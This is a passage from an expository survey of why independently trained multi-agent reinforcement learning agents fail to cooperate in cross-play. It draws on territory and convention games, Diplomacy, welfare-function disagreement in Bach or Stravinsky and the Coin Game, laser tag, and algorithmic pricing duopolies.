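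During training, the agents first became so good at picking apples that they stripped the map. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many as they had when they moved at random. Harvests recovered once the agents learned to tag one another, because fewer of them were then picking at any moment.

In an experiment to test whether an agent would claim a territory, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It kept the others out of a small area, let the apples there grow back, and collected more than they did. The other agents exhausted the apples on most of the rest of the map.

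In another experiment, all twelve agents could tag, and walls divided the map into regions. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the rewards for a long time. On a map where one region had denser apples, the other agents never caught up. When regions had several entrances, or the map had no walls, learning first brought no such advantage.

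Perolat and colleagues did not pair territory-holders from different runs, so we can again only infer that they would be incompatible. This could happen, for example, on a map with two equal apple patches. In run 1, the first player guards the left patch and the second guards the right. In run 2, they do the reverse. If the first player from run 1 meets the second player from run 2, both guard the left patch. They waste time tagging each other while the apples on the right go unpicked.

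More patches make this clash rarer for two players. If each run assigns patches at random, two agents from different runs claim the same patch half the time when there are two patches, but only a quarter of the time when there are four. In the lever game, adding options makes failure more likely, because the players have to choose the same lever. Clashes also become more likely with more players. With four patches, four agents from four different runs would all choose different patches only 24 times in 256, or about 9%.

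If the patches differ in quality, as on the map with one richer region, the clash may no longer be arbitrary, because both agents may want the better patch. They then face a bargaining problem.

### A shared colour among agents with different tastes

In territory and turn-taking, players divide something between them. Sometimes a group instead needs all its members to support one outcome, although they disagree about which is best. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) studies this situation with 24 agents on a field of 685 berry plants, which are initially split equally among five colours. An agent earns 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Agents can change the colour of unripe berries, which ripen faster when more plants share their colour.

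Everyone could eat more if the whole field were one colour, but agents with different tastes want different colours. With two colours and two groups, the game has the same strategic structure as Bach or Stravinsky.

In one long run, eleven agents preferred red, and groups of five, four and four preferred other colours. At first each group planted its own favourite. Later the agents that preferred blue switched to planting red, followed by those that preferred yellow. Free-riding limited how far any convention could spread. Even when all 24 agents preferred the same colour, that colour covered only about 58% of the field, because beyond that point each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others.

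In the experiments, each group of agents developed a convention. Köster and colleagues report no pairings of agents from different runs, so they did not measure whether the conventions were incompatible, and their other results make the answer hard to guess. In one test, they drew the 24 players for each episode from a pool of 12 trained networks, so the most popular taste kept changing. The agents did not learn to switch to the colour that suited the current group, so a newcomer from another run might keep planting its old colour.

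However, separate runs may choose the same colour. When four equal-sized groups had different tastes, the researchers made one colour brighter than the rest, and that colour spread. Such a cue could lead independent runs to the same convention, much as a lever with a different reward does for Other-Play agents. A mismatch might also do limited harm here, because a newcomer still earns 1 for every berry of the wrong colour.

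### Mixing populations in a commons game

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) tested agents from separately trained populations together. One of their games was HarvestPatch, a six-player commons game in which apples grow back only near other apples. They trained populations of one, two, four or eight agents, with five runs for each size. The agent in a population of one learned by playing with copies of itself. In the test, one agent from one population joined five from another.

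If agents fail with strangers because they know only one convention, training in a larger population should help. To check that larger populations were more varied, the researchers estimated how likely two agents from the same population were to choose different actions in the same situation. This probability rose with population size in every game. But in HarvestPatch, population size had no significant effect on the reward of the agent that joined the other group (p = 1.0).

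Population size made no difference in Traffic Navigation, where eight players try to reach their goals without colliding. Larger populations helped in Overcooked and in the team game Capture the Flag, where the Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from 751 for populations of one to 1,145 for populations of sixteen.

The HarvestPatch result does not show that cooperation survives between strangers. It compares populations of different sizes rather than self-play with cross-play, so agents from every population could have lost the same amount of reward when playing with strangers, or none. The score is also the newcomer's own reward, which can be high when the newcomer exploits five restrained companions.

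A related experiment varied the number of maps used in training. In HarvestPatch, agents trained on a single map earned the most when they joined a group trained on 10,000 maps, while agents trained on 10,000 maps earned the least when they joined a group trained on one. This may be because training on many maps teaches restraint, which benefits whoever joins the group. A newcomer's reward in a social dilemma is therefore a poor measure of whether the whole group is cooperating.

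### Alliances in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy provides a direct measurement of how agents trained from different seeds fail to cooperate. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. One player's gain is always a loss for others, but two players can both benefit by joining forces against a third. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the game as a mix of teamwork and betrayal. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk or send messages, so they have to form alliances through their moves.

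In Diplomacy, all players give their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support works only if it exactly matches the attack order. Two allies may have several equally workable plans, since either could attack while the other supports, and they might have a choice of target. If both attack separately, or both support an attack that nobody makes, the plan fails. Each plan can be stable in a group that always follows it, but a player used to a different plan will do badly in that group.

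Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA through self-play alone. They compared it with three agents built on human data. DipNet, by Paquette and colleagues, learned from more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot was one of the strongest earlier agents. HumanDNVI-NPU began with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play, using a learning method close to DORA's. The researchers also trained a second DORA with a different random seed.

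In each test, one agent played with six copies of another. The players split a fixed total score based on how many supply centres each holds, so equally successful agents would average one seventh, or 14.3%.

| Other agent | DORA alone, with six copies of the other agent | Other agent alone, with six copies of DORA |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% | 3.2% |
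| DORA, second run | 7.5% | 3.2% |

The last row is the most informative because the two runs used the same method. Each agent scored far below 14.3% when playing among six copies of the other. A difference in strength alone would not explain this, because the stronger agent should have scored above 14.3%. The same pattern appears between DORA and HumanDNVI-NPU, although HumanDNVI-NPU is strong enough to score 36.3% among six copies of SearchBot. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that different runs may settle into different equilibria.

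DORA does much better when it has nobody to ally with. In a two-player version, France against Austria, it averaged 78% against top human players after a statistical correction for chance. The two players' interests are directly opposed in that version, so DORA doesn't need to guess how an ally will behave.

The evidence for a cross-play failure is strong, but it comes from only two DORA runs, and we can't tell from the scores which habits clashed. Mismatched support orders are a plausible cause, but the researchers did not isolate their effect. Unlike the failure in Bach or Stravinsky, where both players lose, this one benefits the other six players as a group, because scores in Diplomacy always add up to 100% and they gain whatever the outsider loses.

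### Joining a group that already has a convention

If a group's convention is arbitrary, a few examples of its behaviour should tell a newcomer what to do. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, tested this idea. Their method trains a new set of agents together in simulation while also rewarding them for imitating recorded actions of the group that one of them will join. In effect, each agent tries to

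maximise J(π) + λ Σ log π(a | s),

where J(π) is its expected reward in self-play and the sum runs over the recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a. The second term grows as the agent becomes more likely to act as the group did. The weight λ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets the importance of imitation.

The observations only need to tip learning towards the right equilibrium, and the agent learns the rest of the strategy through self-play. Lerer and Peysakhovich support this with a proof for a simplified two-player learning process in games where players have more reason to follow a convention the more closely others follow it. In these games, starting from the observed actions never reduces the set of initial policies that lead to the group's convention, and the right observation enlarges it.

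The researchers tested the method in three games. In the traffic game, ten agents cross a grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 runs, self-play produced two conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. The researchers then placed one agent from one run among nine from another. The agent earned high rewards when the group drove on the same side as it did and lower rewards otherwise, so plain self-play finds the group's convention only by luck. Twenty observations, two for each agent in the group, were enough to guide a newcomer to the group's side of the road. Imitation alone did not produce a competent driver from so little data.

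In the second game, a speaker uses one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible codes, so two runs that chose at random would almost never share a complete code. Agents trained separately performed poorly together. A relatively small number of observations again led to high scores. Imitation alone was enough for a speaker, which only has to learn three symbols, but it failed badly for a listener, which also has to learn how to move.

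The third game is a Stag Hunt. A player earns 1 point for reaching a plant. Two players who reach a stag at the same moment earn 5 points each, but a player who reaches it alone gets nothing. Hunting is therefore a poor choice early in training, when the partner is still bad at it, and agents trained by plain self-play did not learn to hunt together in any run. To create a hunting partner, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents with altered rewards, giving nothing for plants and 0.1 for reaching the stag alone, so this test did not pair ordinary runs of the same method. Newcomers given a moderate number of observations of these hunters often learned to hunt too, and they earned more than two agents trained together by plain self-play.

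The method in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) needs fewer complete observations because it also learns from recordings of actions without the situations that prompted them, much as a visitor might notice that cars keep to the left without knowing what each driver sees. A second network is trained to distinguish the newcomer's actions from the group's, and the newcomer is trained to make them harder to tell apart. With this extra data, as few as two complete observations improved the match with the group's convention. However, if the recorded actions are unrepresentative, the method can push the newcomer towards the wrong convention. All the tasks had fully shared rewards.

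Lerer and Peysakhovich leave games with partly conflicting incentives to future work. Their approach looks promising for alternation. If a newcomer already knows that the group alternates between B and S, seeing one numbered round is enough to work out which rounds are B and which are S. But the method assumes that the group's behaviour is an equilibrium worth joining, and it trains the newcomer to fit in. In a bargaining problem, a newcomer trained this way could learn to accept whatever division it observes, even if it gets the smaller share.

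## The view that agents disagree over how to share the gains

A newcomer that learns to accept whatever division it observes avoids a dispute. Most training methods don't teach agents to defer like this, and the people who train the agents may have different ideas of a fair division. Stastny and colleagues argue in a working draft and a later paper, both from 2021, that these differences are a separate cause of cross-play failure. The later paper calls them normative disagreement.

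The draft opens with a house sale described by the economist Thomas Schelling. A board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 for a house, and the board can't meet again for months. If the seller knows this and is free to bargain, the buyer wins. If the seller has committed himself to $19,000, there is no sale, although a price in between might have suited both sides. A trained policy resembles the buyer's instructions. Training fixes a trade-off between one side's interests and the other's, and a frozen policy can't change that trade-off because it no longer learns.

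### One cooperative outcome or several

When Stastny and colleagues wrote their paper, most research on cooperation between learning agents used social dilemmas like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one cooperative outcome stands out. Two companies that each train an agent to cooperate in such a game will probably mean the same thing by "cooperate", but they may mean different things in a bargaining problem.

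Some Pareto-optimal outcomes have no reasonable principle behind them. Suppose the two matching outcomes in Bach or Stravinsky had payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto-optimal, because the column player gets slightly more from (1, 11). But Stastny and colleagues expect a welfare function to select a Pareto-optimal outcome and to be impartial, meaning that swapping the two players' payoffs does not change the score. An impartial function gives (15, 10) the same score as (10, 15), which is better for both players than (1, 11). So no such function would choose (1, 11), and a player who insisted on it would just be uncooperative.

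The same test doesn't rank (4, 1) against (2, 2). Swapping the payoffs in (4, 1) gives (1, 4), which is still better than (2, 2) for one player and worse for the other. Impartial people can therefore disagree about which outcome to choose.

### Three welfare functions

*Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), which applies bargaining theory to the development of AI models, explains that a bargaining solution usually maximises some joint measure of the players' payoffs, such as their sum, product or minimum. Maximising the sum corresponds to utilitarian moral theory, and maximising the minimum corresponds to egalitarian theory. The product is called the Nash welfare function.

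In the table, V₁ and V₂ are the players' average payoffs. The disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂ are what the players get if they fail to agree, and both are 0 in this game.

| Welfare function | Formula | Always B (4, 1) | Always S (2, 2) | Half B, half S (3, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | V₁ + V₂ | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Egalitarian | min(V₁ − d₁, V₂ − d₂) | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Nash | (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

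The Nash function gives the two pure outcomes equal scores and a mixture of them a higher score. If the players choose B together in a share p of the rounds and S in the rest, they average 2 + 2p and 2 − p. The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is highest at p = 1/2. Each of the three welfare functions therefore has a different best outcome, and LOLA's self-play results clustered around these three outcomes.

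In the Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, that outcome maximizes all three functions. It has the highest sum (6), the highest minimum (3) and the highest product, whether d is 0 or the mutual-defection payoff of 1.

No welfare function is clearly correct, because each has a drawback. If we measure the column player's rewards in units one third as large, B gives (4, 3) and S gives (2, 6). The players' preferences haven't changed, but the utilitarian choice switches from B to S because the totals are now 7 and 8. The egalitarian choice also changes, to B in four rounds out of five, which gives each player an average of 3.6. The Nash choice is still an even mixture, but under the Nash function a player can end up worse off when the available payoffs improve. This can't happen under the egalitarian function.

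According to the draft, no welfare function has all the properties people find appealing, and experiments have not settled which one people prefer. Two careful designers could therefore train their agents on different functions without either making a mistake.

### Why a shared coin works only in symmetric games

A two-player game is symmetric if, whenever the players can reach payoffs (a, b), they can also reach (b, a). Bach or Stravinsky with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3) is symmetric. The shared coin toss described earlier scores at least as high as B or S on every impartial welfare function, so neither player has an impartial reason to object to it. For example, the total payoff stays at 5, the minimum rises from 2 to 2.5, and the product rises from 6 to 6.25.

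A fair coin flip between (4, 1) and (2, 2) gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. This is the best outcome under the Nash function, but a utilitarian would object that the total falls from 5 to 4.5, and an egalitarian would object that the worse-off player gets 1.5 instead of 2. The players could use a biased coin, but agreeing on the bias would raise the same dispute.

Even in a symmetric game, the players need a coin they can both see to decide which outcome to aim for. Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger Of Arrogance*, point out that the two matching outcomes in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky have the same egalitarian score, so players who choose separately can't use that score to pick one. If each player instead tries to minimise the gap between their payoffs, both choose at random. This is fair, but they often fail to match and average only 1.2 each. Stastny and colleagues expect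 that ordinary LOLA agents would also fail in cross-play in the symmetric game. They study the asymmetric version because a shared coin wouldn't solve it.

### How LOLA learns

Stastny and colleagues tested two kinds of learning algorithm: LOLA, which has no explicit welfare function, and amTFT(w), which is given one to follow.

An ordinary learning agent treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the adjustable numbers that define the two policies, the agent changes θ₁ in whatever direction raises its own expected payoff, V₁(θ₁, θ₂). Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* that two such agents usually learn to defect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

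LOLA, the method they introduced, looks one step ahead. The agent tries to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change the partner would make if it were an ordinary learner following its own interests. This change depends on θ₁, so the agent can influence it. Differentiating through the partner's learning step gives the update

change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, and δ and η are step sizes. The first term is the ordinary one. In the other term, ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in the partner's policy affects the agent's payoff, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's own policy affects the direction in which the partner learns. Together they capture what the agent can gain by steering its partner.

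In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection gives its partner a reason to learn to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents learned roughly this strategy, known as tit-for-tat. But LOLA's update doesn't account for fairness. In Bach or Stravinsky, the agents can settle on any pattern that both have reason to keep, and which one they reach depends on where they start.

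### How amTFT(w) learns

The other algorithm builds on approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, designed for games where "cooperate" and "defect" are long sequences of actions rather than single moves. It works as follows:

1. Before the game, the algorithm uses self-play to train a cooperative policy that maximises the players' total reward, and a selfish policy that serves as defection.
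2. During the game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each move, it estimates how much its partner gained by taking the action it took instead of the cooperative one, and adds this to a running total.
3. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. Then it returns to cooperation.

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting once raises a player's payoff by 2 and each round of mutual defection lowers it by 2, so two rounds of punishment outweigh the gain.

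Because the agent tracks gains rather than actions, it tolerates a partner that cooperates in an unfamiliar way if the result is the same. This handles some differences in convention, but Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that cooperative policies from different training runs are interchangeable and always divide the total reward in the same way. They say that without this assumption, the agents would also have to agree on how to cooperate and how to split the gains, and they leave that problem open.

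Stastny and colleagues addressed this problem with amTFT(w), a version of amTFT that trains the cooperative policy to maximise any chosen welfare function w. Their agent punishes with a policy that minimises the partner's reward, whereas the original amTFT agent punishes with one that maximises its own.

For w, they used the utilitarian function and an inequity-averse function, which is the total reward minus a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards. With a large enough penalty, its best outcome in Bach or Stravinsky is S, where the gap is zero. They chose this function because it serves the same purpose as the egalitarian one but is easier to maximise with standard reinforcement learning.

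### Results in Bach or Stravinsky

For the 40 LOLA runs described earlier, the players' total payoff fell from 4.03 in self-play to 2.00 in cross-play.

The self-play average is slightly below what efficient cooperation would give. The row player averaged 2.69. If that came from a mixture of B and S, the column player should have averaged about 1.66, but it averaged 1.34. Some runs must therefore have done poorly, although almost all came close to an efficient outcome. One possible reason is that each LOLA agent assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because the agent expects to shape its partner's learning without adapting in return.

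The amTFT(w) results, also averaged over 40 runs, separate the cases more clearly.

| Pairing | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both inequity-averse, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Two utilitarian agents from different runs lost about 3% of the total, and two inequity-averse agents lost nothing. When a utilitarian agent played with an inequity-averse one, both got nothing. The algorithm and the game were the same in every pairing, so the difference must come from the welfare functions.

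The two agents in a mixed pair do worse than players who choose at random, because one keeps playing B and the other keeps playing S. Neither treats the other as a defector. Suppose the row player is utilitarian and the column player is inequity-averse. The row player expects its partner to choose B and earn 1. The partner instead chooses S and earns 0, so it has lost 1 by deviating, and the row player has no reason to punish it. The column player makes a similar calculation and finds that its partner has lost 2. Both agents therefore repeat their choices for all 100 steps of the game.

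The payoffs were also zero when the agents swapped principles. The inequity-averse row player then aims for S and the utilitarian column player aims for B, although each would earn more from the other outcome. They fail to coordinate because their fixed principles call for different actions and neither agent can respond to the mismatch. Their conflicting interests don't cause the failure in this pairing, since each agent is aiming for the outcome that is better for its partner.

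### Four games on one scale

The later paper compares two social dilemmas with two bargaining problems. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 for any coin it picks up but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour. Both do best over time if each collects only its own colour, but each has an incentive to take every coin. The asymmetric version of the Coin Game is the grid game mentioned earlier, which is both a social dilemma and a bargaining problem.

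To compare games with different payoffs, they defined a normalised score. For a pair of policies π, it is

the maximum over w in W of [w(π) − w(π_d)] / [w* − w(π_d)],

where W is the set of welfare functions in the experiment, w(π_d) is the welfare when cooperation fails, and w* is the highest welfare the players can reach. A pair scores 1 if it does as well as possible according to any function in the set. The score therefore doesn't favour one principle over another.

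For example, suppose W contains the utilitarian and egalitarian functions, whose highest values in Bach or Stravinsky are 5 and 2. Both (4, 1) and (2, 2) then score 1. A pair that earns (1.30, 0.70) gets 2.00 / 5 = 0.40 by the utilitarian function and 0.70 / 2 = 0.35 by the egalitarian one, so its normalised score is the higher value, 0.40. A pair that alternates and earns (3, 1.5) scores only 0.9, because W doesn't contain the Nash function. The score is therefore neutral only between the principles that the researchers included in W.

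| Game | Temptation to defect | Rival fair divisions | Cooperation in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No | Mostly survives |
| Coin Game | Yes | No | Mostly survives |
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes | Falls mildly with the same welfare function and sharply with different ones |
| Asymmetric Coin Game | Yes | Yes | Falls mildly with the same welfare function and sharply with different ones |

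The last column gives the overall pattern across LOLA and amTFT(w), which counts against the idea that agents from different runs fail to cooperate simply because they haven't trained together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, the agents hadn't trained together either, and they could have punished each other, but they mostly cooperated.

The pattern doesn't mean all social dilemmas are easy. According to the draft, some may have several incompatible ways to cooperate, even without a dispute over fairness. The Coin Game, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, is symmetric and has an obvious way to cooperate.

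### When fairness looks like defection

In the asymmetric Coin Game, a Cooperation coin and a Disagreement coin appear at the same time. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and one player benefits from it more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the Disagreement coin. The total reward is highest if both players always go for the Cooperation coin. A fairer arrangement lets the player who benefits less sometimes take a Disagreement coin without the other player retaliating.

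Suppose the red player benefits more from the Cooperation coin and uses amTFT(w) with the utilitarian function. It expects the blue player to join it at every Cooperation coin. A blue player trained to avoid unequal rewards sometimes takes a Disagreement coin instead. Red adds blue's gain to a running total and begins to punish blue when the total gets high enough. It can do so by refusing to collect its own Disagreement coins, which holds up the game for both players. Red punishes blue even though blue was following an impartial principle, because red's test for defection checks only whether blue gained by departing from red's plan.

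Stastny and colleagues found that amTFT(w) agents do punish some of these moves. Pairs from different runs had a normalised score of 0.82 when both agents used the utilitarian function and 0.95 when both used the inequity-averse function. The mixed pair's score of 0.12, mentioned earlier, was for a utilitarian first player and an inequity-averse second player.

The punishment mechanism could explain why swapping the principles raised the score to 0.92, if the first player benefits more from the Cooperation coin. An inequity-averse first player would then tolerate a partner that sometimes takes a Disagreement coin, while a utilitarian second player would never take one. Each agent would be more generous than the other requires, so neither would have a reason to punish. In this game, a difference in principles may do serious harm only when each agent's principle favours that agent.

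### How much the experiments show

The LOLA results alone don't show whether agents disagree about fairness or have settled on different arbitrary conventions. LOLA agents pursue their own payoffs, and chance determines whether a run ends at B, at S or in alternation. In the later paper, Stastny and colleagues labelled LOLA runs by the welfare function that best fitted their behaviour, then compared same-label pairs with different-label pairs. The comparison shows that agents with different habits clash, but it doesn't show that a principle of fairness produced those habits.

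In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all LOLA runs came close to the egalitarian outcome, and the researchers labeled the ones slightly nearer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian". The labels therefore mark only a small difference, and pairs with different labels did little worse than pairs with the same label. The sharp contrast between the two kinds of pairs in that game comes from amTFT(w).

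The amTFT(w) experiments are stronger evidence, because the researchers chose each agent's principle before training. But in Bach or Stravinsky, some agents trained on the utilitarian function learned to play S instead of B, and the researchers discarded them. This is reasonable if the aim is to study agents that follow a known principle. However, an agent that always plays S would have earned nothing when paired with the utilitarian agents that play B. Keeping these runs would have lowered the scores for pairs with the same welfare function and narrowed the gap between them and pairs with different functions. Two companies could therefore agree on a principle and still produce incompatible agents.

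Different training targets can cause failure without any dispute over fairness. In an experiment reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), researchers fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Although both models had the same goal, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The zero payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky have a similar cause, since each agent follows a fixed rule that its partner doesn't share. The normative view adds a reason why designers would choose different rules and might refuse to change them.

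The policies were also very simple. LOLA agents in the matrix games reacted only to the previous pair of actions, and amTFT(w) agents could only cooperate in one way or punish. An agent that noticed the repeated mismatch could switch to its partner's choice and earn something, so more flexible agents would probably lose less than the agents in these experiments did. Stastny and colleagues also tested amTFT agents that can switch between welfare functions. These agents cooperated more but were easier to exploit.

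Other simplifications probably make the problem look smaller than it would be in practice. Each agent fully knew its partner's rewards, and both had the same correct model of the game. Real negotiators have reasons to misstate what they want and may disagree about facts as well as fairness. The experiments covered only two main principles, in games with two players and a few possible agreements. A larger game might offer many more defensible divisions. But the researchers picked functions and payoffs that lead to different outcomes, so the results don't measure how often real designers would choose principles that clash.

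### Later work

The closest follow-up, by Levi and colleagues, bears on whether designers could avoid the problem by agreeing on one welfare function, though it doesn't repeat the cross-play experiments. The researchers know of no single function that leads to a good equilibrium in every game. They show that the egalitarian function works well in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each would rather the other swerved, but not in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Minimising the payoff gap works better there but fails in another game they constructed.

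They also give an example in which different principles don't clash. In the Tandem Game, two agents that maximise their own rewards get −30 each. If each instead uses either the egalitarian function or the one that minimises the gap, both get 0, even when they choose different functions. Different principles cause trouble only in games where they lead to incompatible actions.

Levi and colleagues then let agents learn which welfare function to use. Over many episodes, each agent tries different functions and favours those that bring it the most reward. In Chicken, two such agents learned to stop maximising their own reward directly, while an agent facing an ordinary learner learned to be selfish. This suggests that self-interest can lead agents to adopt fair principles. But these agents adapted to each other over repeated episodes, which frozen policies meeting for the first time can't do.

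*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes "miscoordination", in which agents with the same objective choose incompatible actions, from "conflict", which it defines as any outcome in a mixed-motive game that isn't Pareto-optimal. It predicts that miscoordination will generally become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, while conflict could get worse. Even an agent that understands its partner's principle for sharing the gains may still prefer its own.

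More recent studies place language models in bargaining problems. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) adapts the board game Diplomacy so that players benefit from disarming. It proves that in a small version of the game, where two players border the same neutral province, giving the province to either player can be part of a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which it gets the province, so they have to negotiate or risk a worse outcome for both. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) is closer to the amTFT(w) experiments because it steers language models towards particular ethical principles before they negotiate over resources. It treats the fairness of the result as a product of the negotiation rather than of either model alone.

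Language models may also find cues that the small games lack. In the Bargaining Table, a game in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), two players on a 9 × 9 board each decide who should get each of several disks. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disk's value, and if not, both lose 20% of it. With k disks, there are 2ᵏ ways to agree, all of them equilibria. When paired with recorded choices by human players, the model GPT-oss-120B performed about as well as a cooperative player. The layout of the board may have helped, for example by suggesting that each player should take the nearest disks, whereas the payoff table in Bach or Stravinsky has no such cue.

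In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), Claude 2 was among the best models at reaching agreements with copies of itself, but it ranked lower when it negotiated with other models. This drop could have occurred either because Claude 2 and its partners had different ideas of a fair deal or because its way of negotiating worked best with a partner that negotiated the same way.

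## The view that policies overfit to their training partner: evidence from pricing games

An agent can also fail with new partners because it never learned what to do in the situations they create. During training, it meets only the situations that its own and its partner's choices lead to, and the range of these narrows as the two settle into a routine. The agent becomes skilled in these situations, but its off-path behaviour, meaning what it does in situations the pair rarely or never reaches, stays partly a matter of chance. A new partner leads it into such situations almost at once. On this view, the agent has overfitted to its training partner, much as a statistical model can fit its training data and still predict new data badly.

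An overfitted agent may fail even with a partner that aims for the same outcome and has reached it many times with another agent. This differs from the failures in Hanabi and in Bach or Stravinsky. A Hanabi agent with a private colour code can play well with any partner that uses the same code, and two Bach or Stravinsky agents with the same welfare function aim for the same outcome.

### Joint policy correlation

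Lanctot and colleagues looked for this problem in independent reinforcement learning. Their agents used deep neural networks and moved around a grid world. Each agent could see 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. In laser tag, an agent that hits the other twice with a light beam earns 1 point and sends its target to a starting square. The target loses no points, so a pair's total score equals the number of successful tags in a 1,000-step episode.

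For each map, the researchers built a cross-play matrix, which they called a joint policy correlation matrix, from runs that differed only in their seeds. Each cell gives the two players' total reward, averaged over 100 episodes.

| Game | Same run | Different runs | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small3 map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
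| Laser tag, small4 map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(For small3, the two averages give a loss of 60.7%, slightly less than the paper reports.)

On small2, the agents could see almost the whole map and still lost a third of their score. The loss grew on larger maps, where each agent saw a smaller share of the map. In gathering, the agents collect apples that reappear at a fixed rate and can't tag each other. In pathfinding, both agents earn a point when both reach their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these two games showed almost no loss because the agents didn't need to coordinate. Separate training is therefore harmless when an agent's best action hardly depends on what its partner does.

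They then trained agents against a mixture of policies instead of a single partner. The losses on the three laser tag maps fell to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%. The overfitting view predicts this, since varied partners lead an agent into more situations. But variety would also discourage arbitrary conventions, such as a habit of meeting in one corner of the map, so the scores don't show which effect reduced the losses.

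### Price-setting as a social dilemma

Economists have run similar tests on software that sets prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a duopoly, a market with two firms. In every period, both firms set a price at the same time. Each unit costs a firm 1 to make, and the two products are similar but not identical. With prices p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

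q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

and its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. Economists call this logit demand. We can read q₁ as the share of potential customers who buy from firm 1. The final 1 in the formula stands for the option of buying from neither firm.

If the firms met only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.473. A monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.925, the price that maximises their joint profit. At these prices, the formula gives the following profits.

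| Firm 1 \ Firm 2 | High price (1.925) | Competitive price (1.473) |
|---|---|---|
| **High price (1.925)** | 0.337, 0.337 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| **Competitive price (1.473)** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

This has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. A firm earns more by charging 1.473 than 1.925, whichever of the two its rival charges, but both earn more if both charge 1.925. The most profitable response to a rival charging 1.925 is a smaller undercut, to about 1.66, which earns 0.41. If the rival then priced competitively forever, the undercutting firm would gain about 0.07 once and lose about 0.11 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, the firms can therefore sustain high prices as an equilibrium of the repeated game.

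The firms can also sustain many prices below the monopoly level, and pairs of unequal prices that give one firm more profit. The duopoly therefore also partly resembles a bargaining problem.

Cooperation between the firms is collusion, which harms customers. About 94% of potential customers buy from one of the two firms at the competitive price, but only 73% do at the monopoly price, and they pay more. Failing to cooperate with strangers is a defect in most of the games discussed so far, but here it benefits customers at the firms' expense.

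### How the pricing agents learn

Calvano and colleagues gave each firm a Q-learning agent, which keeps a table of how much profit it expects from each price in each situation. The agents choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. They remember only the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period, the agent updates the entry for the price it just charged:

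new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the next situation).

The learning rate α, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate, was 0.15 in the main experiment. The discount factor δ was 0.95.

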